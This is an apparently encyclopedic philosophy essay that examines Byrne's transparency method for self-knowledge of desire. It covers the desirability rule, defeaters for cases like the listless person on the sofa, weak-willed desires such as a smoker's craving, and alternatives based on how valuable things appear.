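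This dilemma is weaker than it looks. Peanuts are dangerous for some people and harmless for others, but nobody finds out which group they belong to by looking inward. "Desirable for me" might likewise describe how well an option suits me rather than what I want now. Applying Doyle's rule would then require finding out whether chess suits Alex, usually by asking Alex or watching Alex play. The two rules also differ in how mistakes affect them, since someone who overrates chess will probably still be right that they want to play, but could be wrong that Alex does.

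Research on children gives some support to the idea that desirability varies from person to person. *Knowing Our Desires* cites Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman (1995), who found that children recognise at about two and a half that different people want different things. Children typically do not contrast their own beliefs with other people's until after the age of three. If children learned what they wanted from qualities that seemed to belong to the objects themselves, we would expect them to assume that everyone wanted the same things. The finding is a problem for a rule on which a biscuit is simply nice, but less of a problem for a rule about *eating* the biscuit, since a child may well think that eating it would be nice for her and horrible for her brother.

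### The charge of circularity

Byrne gives most attention to the objection that his rule is circular because a person must already know what they want in order to find out what is desirable.

The crudest form of the objection is that "desirable" just means "desired". The rule would then be "If you want to do something, believe that you want to do it", which nobody could fault but explains nothing. According to Cortés Bau, Andreotta rejects the rule for roughly this reason. Byrne replies that this reading ignores the other qualities that make an option desirable, such as being pleasant or excellent. Although the dictionary describes these as qualities that cause people to desire a thing, Roche points out that a person can judge that an option has them without judging that they have any particular desire. Similarly, someone can judge that a wine is intoxicating without judging that anybody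 is drunk.

Shimamura thinks this reply creates a problem for Byrne. "Desirable" can have a *normative* sense, in which there is good reason to pursue the option, or an *explanatory* sense, in which people find a thing desirable if and only if they desire it. The explanatory sense would make the rule reliable, but Byrne would then have to explain how people recognise desirability without first knowing their desires. Byrne uses the normative sense, which avoids this circularity but allows people to judge things desirable without wanting them. In his 2018 book, Byrne distinguishes the sense he intends from "ought to be desired", and Shimamura doubts that this fits with Byrne's earlier answer.

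The explanatory sense may be less hopeless than this suggests. If finding something desirable is the same as desiring it, a person can find it desirable without first knowing that they desire it, just as they can believe it is raining without first knowing that they believe it. But Byrne would then have to say what the person is thinking about the option, other than that they want it.

A less crude version of the objection allows that pleasantness and excellence matter but holds that an option can't be desirable unless the person also desires it. The person on the sofa already seems to be a counterexample. Byrne also argues from what people consider when they make decisions. In his example, he is deciding whether to join an interesting discussion of the mind-body problem that has started in his department's lounge. He wonders whether the others would applaud his remarks or whether he might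 commit a terrible fallacy, but not whether he wants to join in. If joining would make him late for a meeting he wants to attend, what counts against it is that being late is rude, not that he would frustrate one of his desires.

Byrne suggests that people overlook this because the word "reason" has two uses. If he joins the discussion because he wants to, his desire is the reason *why* he joined, just as the failure of a safety device was the reason why the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded. It doesn't follow that his desire was a reason *for* joining, a consideration in its favour.

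This reply works for most decisions. Even Ashwell, who criticizes the rule, agrees that people normally think about the merits of their options and not about their desires. But Byrne claims only that desires rarely figure as considerations, and there may be exceptions. Someone who picks a red balloon over a blue one might have nothing to say in its favour except that they wanted it. If that is all they have to go on, the rule does not explain how they know what they want.

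The last version relies on the view, held by some philosophers, that an option is desirable if and only if the person would want it in ideal conditions, when not drunk, depressed or ignorant. Byrne thinks that all such analyses have problems, but accepts this one for the sake of argument. Someone may be too miserable to want a bike ride but know that he would want one if he were in a better state. His reasoning is circular only if he must know his present desires to know what he would want, and then infers from what he would want that cycling is desirable. Byrne denies both. The person starts from the fact that cycling is enjoyable and invigorating, and can infer that he would want to go if his listlessness lifted.

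The threat is greater when conditions are already ideal. The person could then infer that cycling is desirable from the fact that his conditions are ideal and he wants to go. He would have to know what he wants before he could judge whether cycling is desirable. Byrne replies that people understand ideal conditions mainly as those in which they can desire what is desirable. The person would therefore recognise that his conditions were ideal because he already knew that cycling was desirable and that he wanted to go.

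This part of the reply is weaker. People can often tell that they are sober, cheerful and well informed without considering the merits of cycling, and someone in that state might treat a desire as a sign that an option is good. But to show that the rule is circular, the objector must show that people *have* to judge desirability this way. The analysis doesn't imply that, and with cycling the obvious alternative is to think about the sunshine and the exercise.

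Byrne accepts that some self-knowledge enters into these judgements. He might conclude that he wants to go to the Indian restaurant partly because he knows he likes Indian food. He distinguishes liking from wanting, since a person may want broccoli for their health without liking it, or like bacon cheeseburgers without wanting one. He also thinks that people learn what they like by attending to the world. If someone asks whether he likes a dish he is tasting for the first time, he attends to its flavour. Even rats can tell good tastes from bad, though they presumably know little about their own minds.

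Conlan and colleagues call a rule *illicitly demanding* if a person can't know that its condition holds without some knowledge of their own mind. If the rule is meant to explain that same kind of knowledge, the account is circular. If the knowledge is of another kind, the theorist must still explain it. They make this charge against the belief rule, but it is a useful test for the desirability rule too. Where a person's likes affect what is desirable for them, the rule is not circular, but it is incomplete until Byrne has shown that people can know all their likes by attending to the world, which his remarks about flavour only begin to do.

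### Roche's version

Roche accepts the idea behind the desirability rule but changes the rule in two ways. Byrne's rule applies to options for action, but someone who wants a candidate to win an election may have no options to choose between. Roche therefore applies the method to *states of affairs*, ways things might be. These include a person's own actions, such as going to the gym, and events they can't control.

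Roche also requires the judgement to take everything into account. His example is whether it would be desirable for him to learn the tuba. He values music, enjoys playing instruments and knows a great teacher. But he has no time, prefers strings to brass, and has a bad back that the tuba's weight would make worse. Roche thinks that the question has no clear answer unless "desirable" means desirable *all things considered*. He judges that learning the tuba would not be desirable in that sense, and concludes that he does not want to learn. Such judgements need not take long. If he asked his partner whether it would be desirable for her to learn the tuba, she would say no at once, although she would admit that there were some reasons to learn.

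Roche does not think the word "desirable" is essential. A judgement that something would be good might do just as well, provided the person evaluates it positively. He also does not claim that a desire *is* such a judgement; the method requires only a reliable connection between the two.

The tuba case raises the worry about self-knowledge again, because Roche's preference for strings is a fact about his mind. Roche replies that people can judge what is desirable without thinking about their own minds, and that thinking about their minds doesn't change what the judgement is about. Someone may judge a bridge unsafe partly because they feel afraid when crossing it, but their judgement is still about the bridge. Cortés Bau objects that this judgement may become the judgement that the bridge is unsafe *for me*, but as with peanuts, that can be a judgement about how a thing affects a person.

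Roche also replies that a preference is not a desire, and that people may know their preferences by the transparency method anyway. This reply is less convincing, because preferring strings to brass seems very close to wanting to play strings more than brass. If so, Roche has to rely on knowledge that his method has not yet explained.

Taking all things into account also makes the tedious dinner hard to score. Byrne says the dinner might be better overall than staying at home with a good book, even though the evening with the book is desirable and the dinner isn't. A single column of scores can't represent this, because the dinner would have to score higher than the book to be the better option and lower to be undesirable. So Byrne must be using two scales, one for how good an option is overall and another for something closer to how pleasant or appealing it is.

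Roche's judgement seems to belong on the overall scale. When the diner takes everything into account, including his companion's feelings and the fate of his poems, the dinner is more desirable than an evening that is itself desirable. The dinner should then count as desirable too, and the diner should conclude that he wants to go. Roche could reply that the diner wants only to get his poems published, which is a different state of affairs from eating the curry. But Roche counts the effect on his back against learning the tuba, so it is hard to see why the effect on the poems should not count in favour of the dinner. Roche thinks that Byrne may also have had all-things-considered judgements in mind, in which case Byrne has the same problem.

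### Preference and strength of desire

The desirability rule yields the same self-ascription for the Indian restaurant at 9 and the sushi bar at 8, but the diner also knows which he would rather have. Byrne distinguishes wanting something from preferring it to everything else, and leaves preference aside for lack of space. In an earlier paper he remarked that he can investigate his preferences "by attending to the beer and the wine". This suggests a further rule: if one option is more desirable than another, believe that you prefer it.

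Such a rule would give the right answer about the restaurants, but it would not explain how people know the strength of their desires, which can differ from how desirable they judge the options to be. Someone deciding how to spend Sunday may judge that visiting his grandmother and watching the football would both be desirable, and the visit slightly more so, yet know that he wants to watch the football more. He could learn from the desirability rule that he wants to do both, but if he went by which was more desirable, he would get the order wrong.

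## A person who judges a bike ride desirable and stays on the sofa

Sometimes a person judges that something would be desirable but does not want it at all. In one of Byrne's examples, he is lying on the sofa, miserable. He knows that the sun is shining and that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up, but he does not want to go. He has no stronger desire to stay where he is either, because he doesn't care what he does. Philosophers call this kind of listlessness *accidie*.

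If the person on the sofa followed the desirability rule, he would wrongly conclude that he wants to go cycling. Byrne can accept an occasional error, since he claims only that the rule usually leads to true beliefs. But this person doesn't make the error, because he knows that he doesn't want to go. If people ordinarily learn what they want by following the rule, Byrne has to explain why this person doesn't follow it, and how the person knows that he lacks the desire.

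*Knowing Our Desires* calls such cases "desire-free valuing", and Ashwell thinks they are common. She knows that she should get up when her alarm rings and that the salad is the healthy choice, but she knows that she wants neither to get up nor to eat the salad. Byrne can deal with the salad fairly easily, because his rule requires an option to be desirable outright and the salad is desirable in only one respect. The bike ride is harder because he knows it would be thoroughly pleasant.

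### Byrne's defeater

People usually expect rain when they see dark grey clouds, but not if a forecaster they trust has predicted a dry, overcast day. Their belief that the day will be dry is a *defeater*, a belief that stops someone from drawing a conclusion they would otherwise reach by following a rule. Byrne looks for a belief that would stop the person on the sofa from concluding that they want to go for a bike ride.

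This person's belief that he won't go cycling can't be what stops him from concluding that he wants to, because people often know that they want to do things they are not going to do. For example, Byrne really wants to read *Mind and World*, a philosophy book, this evening, but he knows he won't because he doesn't have it with him.

His belief that he intends to stay on the sofa doesn't seem enough to explain why he doesn't conclude that he wants to go cycling. The diner who would enjoy both restaurants intends to go to the Indian one and still knows that he wants sushi. Byrne thinks the difference is that the Indian restaurant is a desirable place to go, while staying on the sofa has almost nothing in its favour, so if the person on the sofa really wanted to go cycling, he would presumably go.

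Byrne therefore proposes that someone who knows an option is desirable will not conclude that they want it if they believe that:

- they intend to do something else;
- they cannot do both;
- the other thing is neither desirable nor better overall.

Each condition prevents the defeater from blocking too much. Without the condition about intention, any worthless alternative would trigger it. The diner could spend the evening staring at a wall, but he doesn't intend to, so this possibility is no reason to doubt that he wants sushi. The condition about not being able to do both matters if, say, a cyclist intends to hum an irritating tune all afternoon. Humming has nothing in its favour, but he can hum while cycling, so his intention to hum is no reason to doubt that he wants to cycle.

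The last condition requires that the other option be neither desirable nor better overall. If the condition allowed a desirable alternative, the diner could not know that he wants sushi once he had decided on the Indian restaurant. It also excludes options that are better overall, because the diner who goes to the tedious dinner for that reason can still know that he would have liked to stay at home with a good book.

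Byrne's explanation also relies on the bicycle being within reach, which his conditions leave out. Suppose he doesn't have *Mind and World* with him one evening and watches a dreary quiz show instead. He intends to watch the show, believes he can't read the book at the same time, and thinks watching is neither desirable nor better than reading. The defeater would then stop him from concluding that he wants to read the book, although he knows that he does. Byrne could say that the desirability rule does not apply because reading the book is not an option that evening, but then the rule can't explain how he knows that he wants to read it. It would be better to add a condition to the defeater that the person believes they could do the desirable thing if they chose to.

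### How he knows that he does not want to go

A defeater explains why the person on the sofa does not believe that he wants to go cycling, but not how he knows that he *doesn't* want to. Byrne's companion rule, NODES, covers only undesirable options such as the tedious dinner.

This rule does not help in the sofa case, because the bike ride is desirable. Byrne answers that the beliefs that make up the defeater also support the conclusion that the person does not want to go. The bicycle is right there and staying on the sofa has no merit, so nothing would be stopping him if he wanted to go.

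"I don't want to go" can mean that a person lacks a desire to go or that they have a desire *not* to go. The diner who dreads the dinner has a desire not to go, while the person on the sofa merely lacks a desire to go. Byrne's explanation gets this right, because staying on the sofa when nothing is preventing the ride suggests that the person has no desire to cycle, but not that they want to avoid it.

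However, a friend could reason the same way. If she knew that he thought the ride would be lovely and the sofa was pointless, and that he intended to stay on it, she could also conclude that he didn't want to go. His only advantage is that she has to ask him what he thinks and intends. His special access to his lack of desire therefore comes entirely from his special access to his judgements and intentions.

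### How much a defeater improves reliability

Suppose someone judges 100 options desirable and wants 90 of them. If they followed the desirability rule every time, they would ascribe 100 desires to themselves and be right about 90. If a defeater blocked the rule for 6 of the 10 options they don't want and for none of the others, they would ascribe 94 desires to themselves and be right about 90, or about 96%.

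In general, if a person wants a fraction *a* of the options they judge desirable, and the defeater blocks a fraction *b* of the rest and nothing else, the proportion of true self-ascriptions is

> *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Here *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6. If the person wanted only 60 of the 100 options, the same defeater would block 24 of the 40 unwanted ones. Of the remaining 76 self-ascriptions, 60 (about 79%) would be true, so a defeater this good can't make up for a poor match between judgement and desire.

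A defeater can also block self-ascriptions that would have been true, as in the quiz show case. If it blocked 9 of the 90 wanted options as well as the 6 unwanted ones, 81 of the remaining 85 self-ascriptions would be true. This is still about 95%, but the person would have lost a way of knowing about 9 of their desires.

The original defeater leaves 4 false self-ascriptions out of 94, which is probably reliable enough for knowledge. But if people know that they do not want those four things, the rule predicts four mistakes that they do not make. So even if the rule is reliable, it may not describe how people think about their desires.

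### When staying put is attractive too

Ashwell argues that the defeater misses many such cases. She changes the example so that the couch is comfortable and staying there takes less effort than getting up. The person still intends to stay, but staying is now desirable too, so the defeater doesn't apply. The desirability rule then implies that the person should believe they want to exercise, yet they may not want to, and may know that they don't. Ashwell's version of the defeater omits Byrne's words "nor better overall", but this doesn't affect her example, because his full condition also requires that staying not be desirable.

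In her other example, she judges that having children in a loving, supportive environment would be valuable, but she finds in herself no desire to have any. This isn't a case of laziness. She is drawn only to a childless life, which she thinks also has a lot going for it, and she intends to remain childless.

Ashwell allows that Byrne might find further defeaters, but it is hard to see how one could work if it depends only on what a person intends and how desirable they judge their options. The diner judges both restaurants desirable and intends to go to the Indian one, just as Ashwell judges both lives desirable and intends to live one of them. Yet the diner also wants sushi, while Ashwell does not want the other life. A defeater based on the pattern they share would either fail to cover Ashwell's case or stop the diner from knowing that he wants sushi.

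Byrne might appeal to what each person would do if his first choice were unavailable. The diner is ready to go to the sushi bar if the Indian restaurant is closed, whereas the person on the couch might just move to an armchair, rather than go cycling, if someone else took the couch. This would distinguish those two cases, but it is less useful for the choice of whether to have children, because someone who could not remain childless would have children whether or not she wanted them.

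Byrne replies in his 2018 book, which Roche quotes, that cycling may strike a person as having significant good features, but a bad one, such as being tiring, can trump them all. The person would then not judge cycling desirable outright, so the desirability rule would not apply. As Roche points out, this does not deal with someone who judges cycling desirable *all things considered*. The reply also fits poorly with Byrne's original example, in which he knows that the exercise will cheer him up and that the ride is desirable. Byrne's talk of how cycling "strikes" someone is close to Ashwell's own proposal that people know their desires from how valuable things appear to them rather than from how valuable they judge them to be.

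Roche's first suggestion is similar to Byrne's. The person on the couch may judge that cycling is desirable in some respects but undesirable overall. Their apathy may even contribute to this judgement, since any effort can seem enormous to someone in a low mood. This plausibly describes some people on couches, but others would say that the ride would be fun and well worth the effort, and that they still don't want to go. Roche would have to hold that these people are all mistaken about their own judgement, and nothing in the example suggests this.

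The suggestion works even less well for Ashwell's other example. The woman in it may think a childless life would be better for her, but that doesn't make having children undesirable, just as preferring the Indian restaurant doesn't make the sushi bar undesirable. If Roche counted an option as undesirable whenever the person judged another one better, he could no longer account for the diner's desire for sushi.

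Roche also suggests that the person may not be using the transparency method. They may instead infer that they don't want to go cycling from evidence about their behaviour, their circumstances or their other mental states. Roche thinks people can use this kind of evidence about themselves just as they use it about others. Someone with no desire for children might notice that she never pictures herself with a baby and feels no disappointment at the thought of not having one.

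This is the better of his two replies because it allows the person to judge the option desirable without wanting it. It also fits Byrne's claim that people *typically* learn their desires from the desirability rule. But it makes the rule less important. If people can tell quickly and confidently from such evidence that they do not want something, they can presumably often tell from the same kind of evidence that they do. Someone who pictures herself with a baby every day, and is sad at the thought of never having one, would not need to consider whether having children is desirable. Roche would then need a reason to think that she learns what she wants from judging that having children is desirable, and not from this evidence.

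### Deciding to stay because one does not want to go

Ashwell also doubts that the defeater gives the right explanation even when it gives the right answer. She imagines herself wondering whether to go for a run. She thinks it would be best to go, but she just doesn't want to, so she decides not to. Here she knows she lacks the desire before she forms the intention to stay. If so, she can't have learned that she lacks it by noticing what she intends.

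People usually decide by weighing the merits of their options, but the defeater is meant for unusual cases, in which a person intends to do something that has nothing to recommend it. Ashwell argues that the only reason such a person can give for staying on the couch is that they do not want to do the worthwhile thing. They must therefore appeal to their lack of desire when they decide to stay, which requires them to know about it already.

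The argument depends on a hasty inference from the reason a person can give to one they must have considered. A lack of desire can keep someone on the sofa without their thinking about it. If asked afterwards why they stayed, they might work out that they had not wanted to go. People can also form an intention without any reason for choosing one option over another. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Byrne imagines mixing vodka and orange juice. He thinks it makes no difference which he pours first, but he can intend to pour the vodka first and know that he intends this. Someone in a torpor might settle on the sofa in much the same way, although they pass up something better by doing so.

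Ashwell may therefore be wrong that people must always know their desires first in these cases. But her argument requires only that they sometimes do, and her runner seems ordinary. Until the runner decides, she has no intention to stay, so Byrne's defeater does not apply. She already judges that a run would be desirable. If she followed the desirability rule at that moment, she would believe that she wants to go, although she thinks she does not.

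Roche's appeal to other evidence could help here. As the runner imagines putting on her shoes, she may feel a heaviness and take it as a sign that she does not want to go. But then the feeling explains how she knows, and she would know whether or not she formed any intention. Byrne's defeater is more plausible for people who have already decided to stay on the sofa than for people who are still deciding whether to get up.

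### How one knows what one intends

The defeater includes a belief about what one intends, so Byrne concludes that a full account of how people know their desires depends partly on how they know their intentions. Ashwell grants that this need not undermine the transparency method if people also know their intentions by considering the world. Byrne accepts that if they do not, his account of desire is in doubt.

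In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Byrne suggests that a person infers "I intend to do it" from "I will do it", a premise about what will happen, not about the person's present state of mind. For example, someone who has decided to go to a dinner party may simply announce, "I will go." Byrne rejects the view that people infer what they intend from what is best, because in his example of the vodka and orange juice, neither order is better.

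This rule also needs a defeater. Byrne borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone says "I am going to fail this exam". The speaker might be announcing a plan to fail, but more likely they are predicting failure because they have skipped the lectures. Similarly, a runner knows that a marathon will wear down their shoes but does not intend to wear them down. In both cases the belief about the future rests on evidence. Byrne therefore holds that people who believe they will do something will not infer that they intend to do it if they think their belief rests on good evidence.

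On this account, the person on the sofa thinks "I will stay here", does not take this to be a prediction from evidence, and concludes that he intends to stay. He can then conclude that he does not want to go cycling. But he might think, "I know what I'm like on afternoons like this, and I'll be here until dinner." That is a prediction from evidence, so he would not infer an intention to stay. Byrne's defeater for desire would then not apply, and the desirability rule would imply that he wants to go. A very listless person may never have formed an intention to stay, yet he still seems to know that he doesn't want to go.

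Boyle objects, in line with his view of belief, that "I will" is not a neutral premise when it comes from a decision, because the speaker is already implicitly aware of the intention. Byrne replies that the premise is only about what will happen. If "I will walk" had a special meaning that implied an intention, "I intend to walk" would follow by ordinary deduction, and Boyle would still have to explain how the speaker knew the premise.

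Kieran Setiya independently developed a similar view in *Knowledge of Intention* (2011). As Ashwell summarises it, people know what they intend by knowing what they are doing, and they know what they are doing without observing themselves. Forming an intention normally gives a person this knowledge, so someone who decides to stay on the sofa normally knows what they are doing because they have decided to do it. Byrne notes one important difference from his own view, which is that Setiya does not think the person makes an inference.

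Sarah Paul argues in *The transparency of intention* (2015) that the transparency method fails for intention. According to seminar notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, she thinks no fact about the world matches people's intentions closely enough. People can intend to do what they think is not best, choose between options when neither is better, or intend to do something without believing that they will. For example, someone may intend to stay on the sofa all afternoon but doubt that they will, because a friend who always drags them out is coming round. They don't believe "I will stay here", so they could not infer their intention from it. Paul proposes instead that people ascribe intentions to themselves based on their decisions.

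Baker, in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy*, accepts Byrne's rule for the sake of argument and asks how people could know when its defeater applies. He imagines two men on their way to a party who have the same record of overeating, and who each believe they will eat too much cake. The first is only predicting this. He expects to form the intention when he arrives, but knows he doesn't have it yet. The second already intends to overeat and knows it. Since they have the same evidence, the difference must be that only the first man's belief is *based* on it.

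To apply the defeater correctly, each man therefore has to know why he believes that he will overeat. The men can use Byrne's belief rule to learn what they believe, but not why they believe it. Baker argues that they couldn't learn this from any similar rule, because people can have the same beliefs and the same evidence but hold those beliefs for different reasons. He concludes that Byrne needs a special capacity for self-knowledge after all, so his theory would lose the economy that was meant to count in its favor.

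Byrne could drop the requirement that people have a belief about where their belief came from. Perhaps believing that they will do something leads people to ascribe an intention to themselves only if the belief comes from a decision rather than from evidence. The two men would then not need to know why they believe that they will overeat. But their minds would have to respond differently to two beliefs with the same content, and it is doubtful that this would count as reasoning from the world. If it does not, the person on the sofa relies on something other than such reasoning to know that he intends to stay, and so to know, in the way Byrne describes, that he does not want to go cycling.

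## A smoker who wants a cigarette and judges it bad to have one

People also want things they judge undesirable. Roche imagines a smoker, Sinclair, who has recently decided that he urgently needs to quit. He judges that having a cigarette on his next break would be undesirable, all things considered. Yet he keeps checking his watch and glancing at a co-worker's purse, where he knows there are cigarettes. He says "I'd love to have a cigarette" when he means to say "a coffee". If anyone asked him whether he wanted a cigarette, he would have to admit that he did.

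The desirability rule can't explain how the smoker knows he wants a cigarette, because it applies only to options that a person judges desirable. Byrne's companion rule, for undesirable options, would lead him to conclude wrongly that he does not want one. The defeater that Byrne devised for the person on the sofa doesn't help, because it only stops people from concluding that they want something.

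In a milder example, Ashwell wants another glass of wine despite having good evidence that more would be a bad idea. Shimamura describes finishing a slice of cheesecake and craving another, while expecting to feel sick and regret it, and points out that people need to know about such cravings to control them. Roche recounts a much darker case from the philosopher Gary Watson's 1975 article *Free Agency*, in which a frustrated mother briefly wants to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She knows that she wants to, but she does not judge it desirable.

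Desires like these need not come from appetite or rage. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, gives the example of someone who decides it would be good to start cycling to work but still wants to drive. Another person thinks spending a day rewatching old films would be a waste but wants to do it anyway.

Some apparent conflicts disappear when one looks at exactly what the person judges. Roche might judge that eating a lot of fatty food is undesirable in general but desirable tonight, because a restaurant is bringing back his favourite dish for one evening. The desirability rule then correctly implies that he wants to eat it tonight. Sinclair's conflict remains, because his judgement and his craving are both about a cigarette on this break. Webber considers a similar reply, that the reluctant cyclist wants only one aspect of driving, such as how little effort it takes. That may be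 true of some people, but others want driving as a whole, which they have judged to be worse.

### Urges and desires

Roche first suggests that Sinclair has an *urge* for nicotine but no desire for a cigarette. He suggests that urges are always conscious, whereas a person can have a desire without thinking about it. Desires also respond at least somewhat to reasons, while urges do not. Roche takes a further difference from the philosopher Jordi Fernández, who holds that a child without the concept of sexual intercourse can have a sexual urge but cannot desire sex.

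This is plausible for the mother at the bath, whose impulse passes in a moment. Watson himself considered that she might have only an urge, though he thought people can desire things they do not value even if she is not an example. The claim is less plausible for the person who wants to watch old films. That want could persist at the back of their mind all morning, and it might vanish if they learned the only available copies were badly dubbed. By Roche's criteria it is a desire, but it still conflicts with their judgement about how to spend the day.

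Calling Sinclair's state an urge rather than a desire would not solve the problem. Roche admits that people often use the two words interchangeably, and that Sinclair might well say he really wants a cigarette. Byrne rejected the best-option rule because it did not fit what the reluctant diner would say about himself. The companion rule does not fit what Sinclair would say about himself either, whether his state is a desire or an urge.

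Someone who separates urges from desires must also explain how people know their urges. Fernández, as Ashwell reports, describes an urge as a state in which a person finds it unpleasant not to be in some other state. For example, a thirsty person finds it unpleasant not to be drinking. He thinks people know about desires based in bodily need through such urges, and he counts this knowledge as transparent. But on part of his account, a desire-like state directly causes the belief that one has the desire, without inference. Ashwell objects that this is very like the internal scanner that the transparency method was supposed to replace.

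### Letting other evidence decide

Roche does not rely on the distinction between urges and desires. He also suggests that Sinclair, like the person on the couch, infers what he wants from other evidence, such as his behaviour, mental images and anxiety.

The inference could replace the transparency method in two ways. Sinclair might *bypass* the method, because the evidence that he wants a cigarette is so obvious that he never needs to ask whether having one would be desirable. Or he might first conclude from his judgement that he does not want a cigarette, then *override* that conclusion when he notices the evidence that he does and is more confident that he wants one.

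Roche holds that introspection is by definition a better source of self-knowledge than inference. He accepts that inference can sometimes override it, since introspection is fallible and people can't always tell which of their beliefs came from it. But if inference overrides introspection in Sinclair's case, he must be at least briefly inclined to believe that he doesn't want a cigarette. People who are trying to give up smoking do sometimes insist that they don't want one, but many never doubt that they do. Roche would have to say that everyone who never doubts it bypasses the method.

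He also remarks that without the evidence, it would be more natural to suppose that Sinclair would ascribe to himself a desire that matches his judgement. Webber's reluctant cyclist is a good test of this. Over breakfast, the cyclist judges that cycling would be better and knows at once that he wants to drive. He isn't anxious, and he doesn't need to picture his car. He could infer something from his habit of driving, but he would have the same habit on a morning when he felt like cycling. If he still knows that he wants to drive, something other than the evidence Roche describes must explain how he knows.

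### Desires that feel like someone else's

Richard Moran expects his version of the transparency method to fail for people like Sinclair, and thinks this failure shows that something is wrong with how they relate to the desire. On his view, a rational person can find out what they want by considering what is worth wanting. Someone who wants to change jobs, for example, has beliefs about the present job and the alternatives, and should stop wanting to change if those beliefs turn out to be false. Other desires, such as those that come with hunger or exhaustion, come over a person. Moran says that people are *estranged* from any desire that they can't know about by considering whether its object is valuable, and that they know about it only as they might know about somebody else's desire.

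Ashwell replies that this conflates two different experiences. A patient who learns of an unconscious desire from a therapist's interpretation of her dreams has only a theory about herself. But when Ashwell wants to watch yet another episode of a generic crime drama instead of working, the desire does not feel like someone else's. She feels guilty about it, and so treats it as her own.

Moran could answer that estrangement depends on whether a desire responds to one's reasons, and that feeling guilty does not change this. Sinclair's craving persists whatever he concludes about his health. But that answer explains only why he can't argue himself out of the craving, not how he knows he has it. Ashwell adds that if Moran has to allow a direct causal link between a weak-willed desire and the belief that one has it, he needs a reason to deny that people know all their desires that way. She thinks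 asking what one ought to want is often a way of forming a desire, or of assessing one already noticed.

Shimamura finds Moran's restriction arbitrary. Someone who craves cheesecake attends to its silky surface and smell, not to their own mind. The craving arrives without deliberation and comes with vivid feelings, but someone who sees that it is raining also forms a belief without deliberation and has a vivid experience, and no defender of the transparency method excludes such beliefs.

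### What the method takes for granted

Webber argues that Moran's method could not be the basic way of knowing even the desires it covers. His argument depends on what "desirable" means. If it means *good*, the method is unreliable, because it is quite normal for people's desires not to follow their judgements about what is good. Moran conceded in a 2004 reply to critics that an activity might appeal to him because it was disgusting, and that he would still acknowledge the desire as his own.

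If "desirable" instead means *attractive to me*, the person thinking of changing jobs has to consider how much they want a shorter commute or different colleagues, so they need to know some of their desires before they can apply the method. The only other way Moran describes of getting such knowledge is to observe one's own behaviour, and Webber gives two reasons why this is inadequate. Anyone who had observed the person closely enough could make the same calculation, so the result would not be distinctively first-personal. Behaviour is also ambiguous. In Jean-Paul Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel decides to drown his cats in the Seine to prove that he is not the sentimental man people take him for, but at the water's edge he can't do it. He had plenty of evidence of how he treated his cats, but he had misread it.

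Webber finds another source of knowledge in Sartre's philosophy. Sartre held that people mostly experience their desires as features of the world. To someone who wants to get to work on time, the alarm clock sounds like a demand to get up, and to someone who is thirsty, a glass of water looks inviting. Someone running for a tram is usually thinking about the tram, but can also attend to how it appears to them, as something to be caught. Sartre called this shift of attention *pure reflection*. Webber argues that it gives people direct knowledge of their desires without looking inward, since they are still attending to the tram.

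The same shift answers the question about jobs. The person can think about the commute and notice whether it seems arduous, without first listing their desires. This weakens Webber's argument that judging attractiveness requires prior self-knowledge, because noticing that a prospect is attractive may be how people find out what they want. It also gives Sinclair a simple way of knowing what he wants, since the cigarettes in the purse look inviting to him whatever he thinks of smoking.

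Pure reflection is limited because attending to how a prospect seems can tell a person only about the desires that affect how it seems at that moment. Webber says that Daniel should have reflected on his desires about the cats before he decided, but the prospect of drowning them may have seemed quite different in his flat than it did at the river.

### How good a thing looks

Ashwell makes a similar proposal in response to the failures of Byrne's account. She suggests that people learn what they want from how valuable things *appear* to them, rather than from how valuable they judge them to be. She compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Similarly, another glass of wine can look attractive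 to someone who is convinced that it would do them no good.

A person can also make a judgement without a matching appearance. They may believe that there is a tree behind a fence because someone told them so, although they can't see it. Likewise, Ashwell believes that flossing is desirable because her dentist says so, but it doesn't appeal to her and she doesn't want to do it. Someone may also believe that a hobby is as worthwhile as ever because they remember loving it, though it no longer appeals to them. This is like believing that a tree is still there after closing one's eyes.

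The proposal therefore covers both the smoker and the person on the sofa, as the table shows. In the last three columns, "yes" means "I want to" and "no" means "I don't want to".

| Option | Judged desirable overall | Looks appealing | Byrne's two rules | Going by appearances | What the person would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi in good company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bike ride, from the sofa | Yes | No | Yes, unless the defeater applies | No | No |
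| Flossing on a dentist's advice | Yes | No | Yes, unless the defeater applies | No | No |
| Another glass of wine | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sinclair's cigarette | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Ashwell's proposal also distinguishes two people whom Byrne's rules treat alike, since neither judges staying put to be valuable. The first is Byrne's person on the sofa, who doesn't want to stay there. On Ashwell's account, this is because staying doesn't appeal to him any more than cycling does. The second is Ashwell herself, who often wakes up judging that she should exercise and that staying in bed is not valuable. But staying in bed looks very good to her, and she knows that she wants to stay there.

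### What appearances cost

The transparency method was supposed to need only abilities that people have anyway. Ashwell admits that her version probably needs more. People would have to be able to see value in things, or at least seem to see it, and their desires would have to cause these appearances, since otherwise the appearances would not indicate what they want. She suspects that this causal connection serves only self-knowledge, which would make it the kind of special mechanism that Byrne wanted to avoid. Baker takes this as a reason to think that Byrne's account of desire can succeed only by giving up its economy.

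The link between wanting something and its looking good would be easier to accept if it did more than help people learn what they want. Ashwell suggests in a note that desire might itself normally involve a way of finding out what is valuable, just as eyesight is a way of finding out what is nearby. The link would then exist whether or not anyone used it to learn about their own mind.

Ashwell develops the idea in a later chapter, *Projection, Desire, and Transparency*. According to Andreotta and Winokur, in *Thinking Through Transparency*, she starts from the observation that moods and emotions change how the world looks to people. On her view, desires do this too, through *projection*. A person who wants something sees it as having a certain kind of value, so the desire shows in how the world looks to them. If projection already explains why an anxious person finds an ordinary street threatening,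 Ashwell has a reason to accept it that is independent of self-knowledge. She claims less for projection than Byrne does for his rules. She does not argue that people know all their desires this way, and Andreotta and Winokur note that, even where projection applies, she allows that it may be only part of the explanation.

Shimamura objects that the proposal is no longer a transparency method. "Is it desirable?" is a question about the world, but "Does it appear desirable to me?" is a question about one's own mind, and Ashwell has not explained how people answer the second question by looking outward. Webber would reply that people who notice how a tram looks are still looking at the tram.

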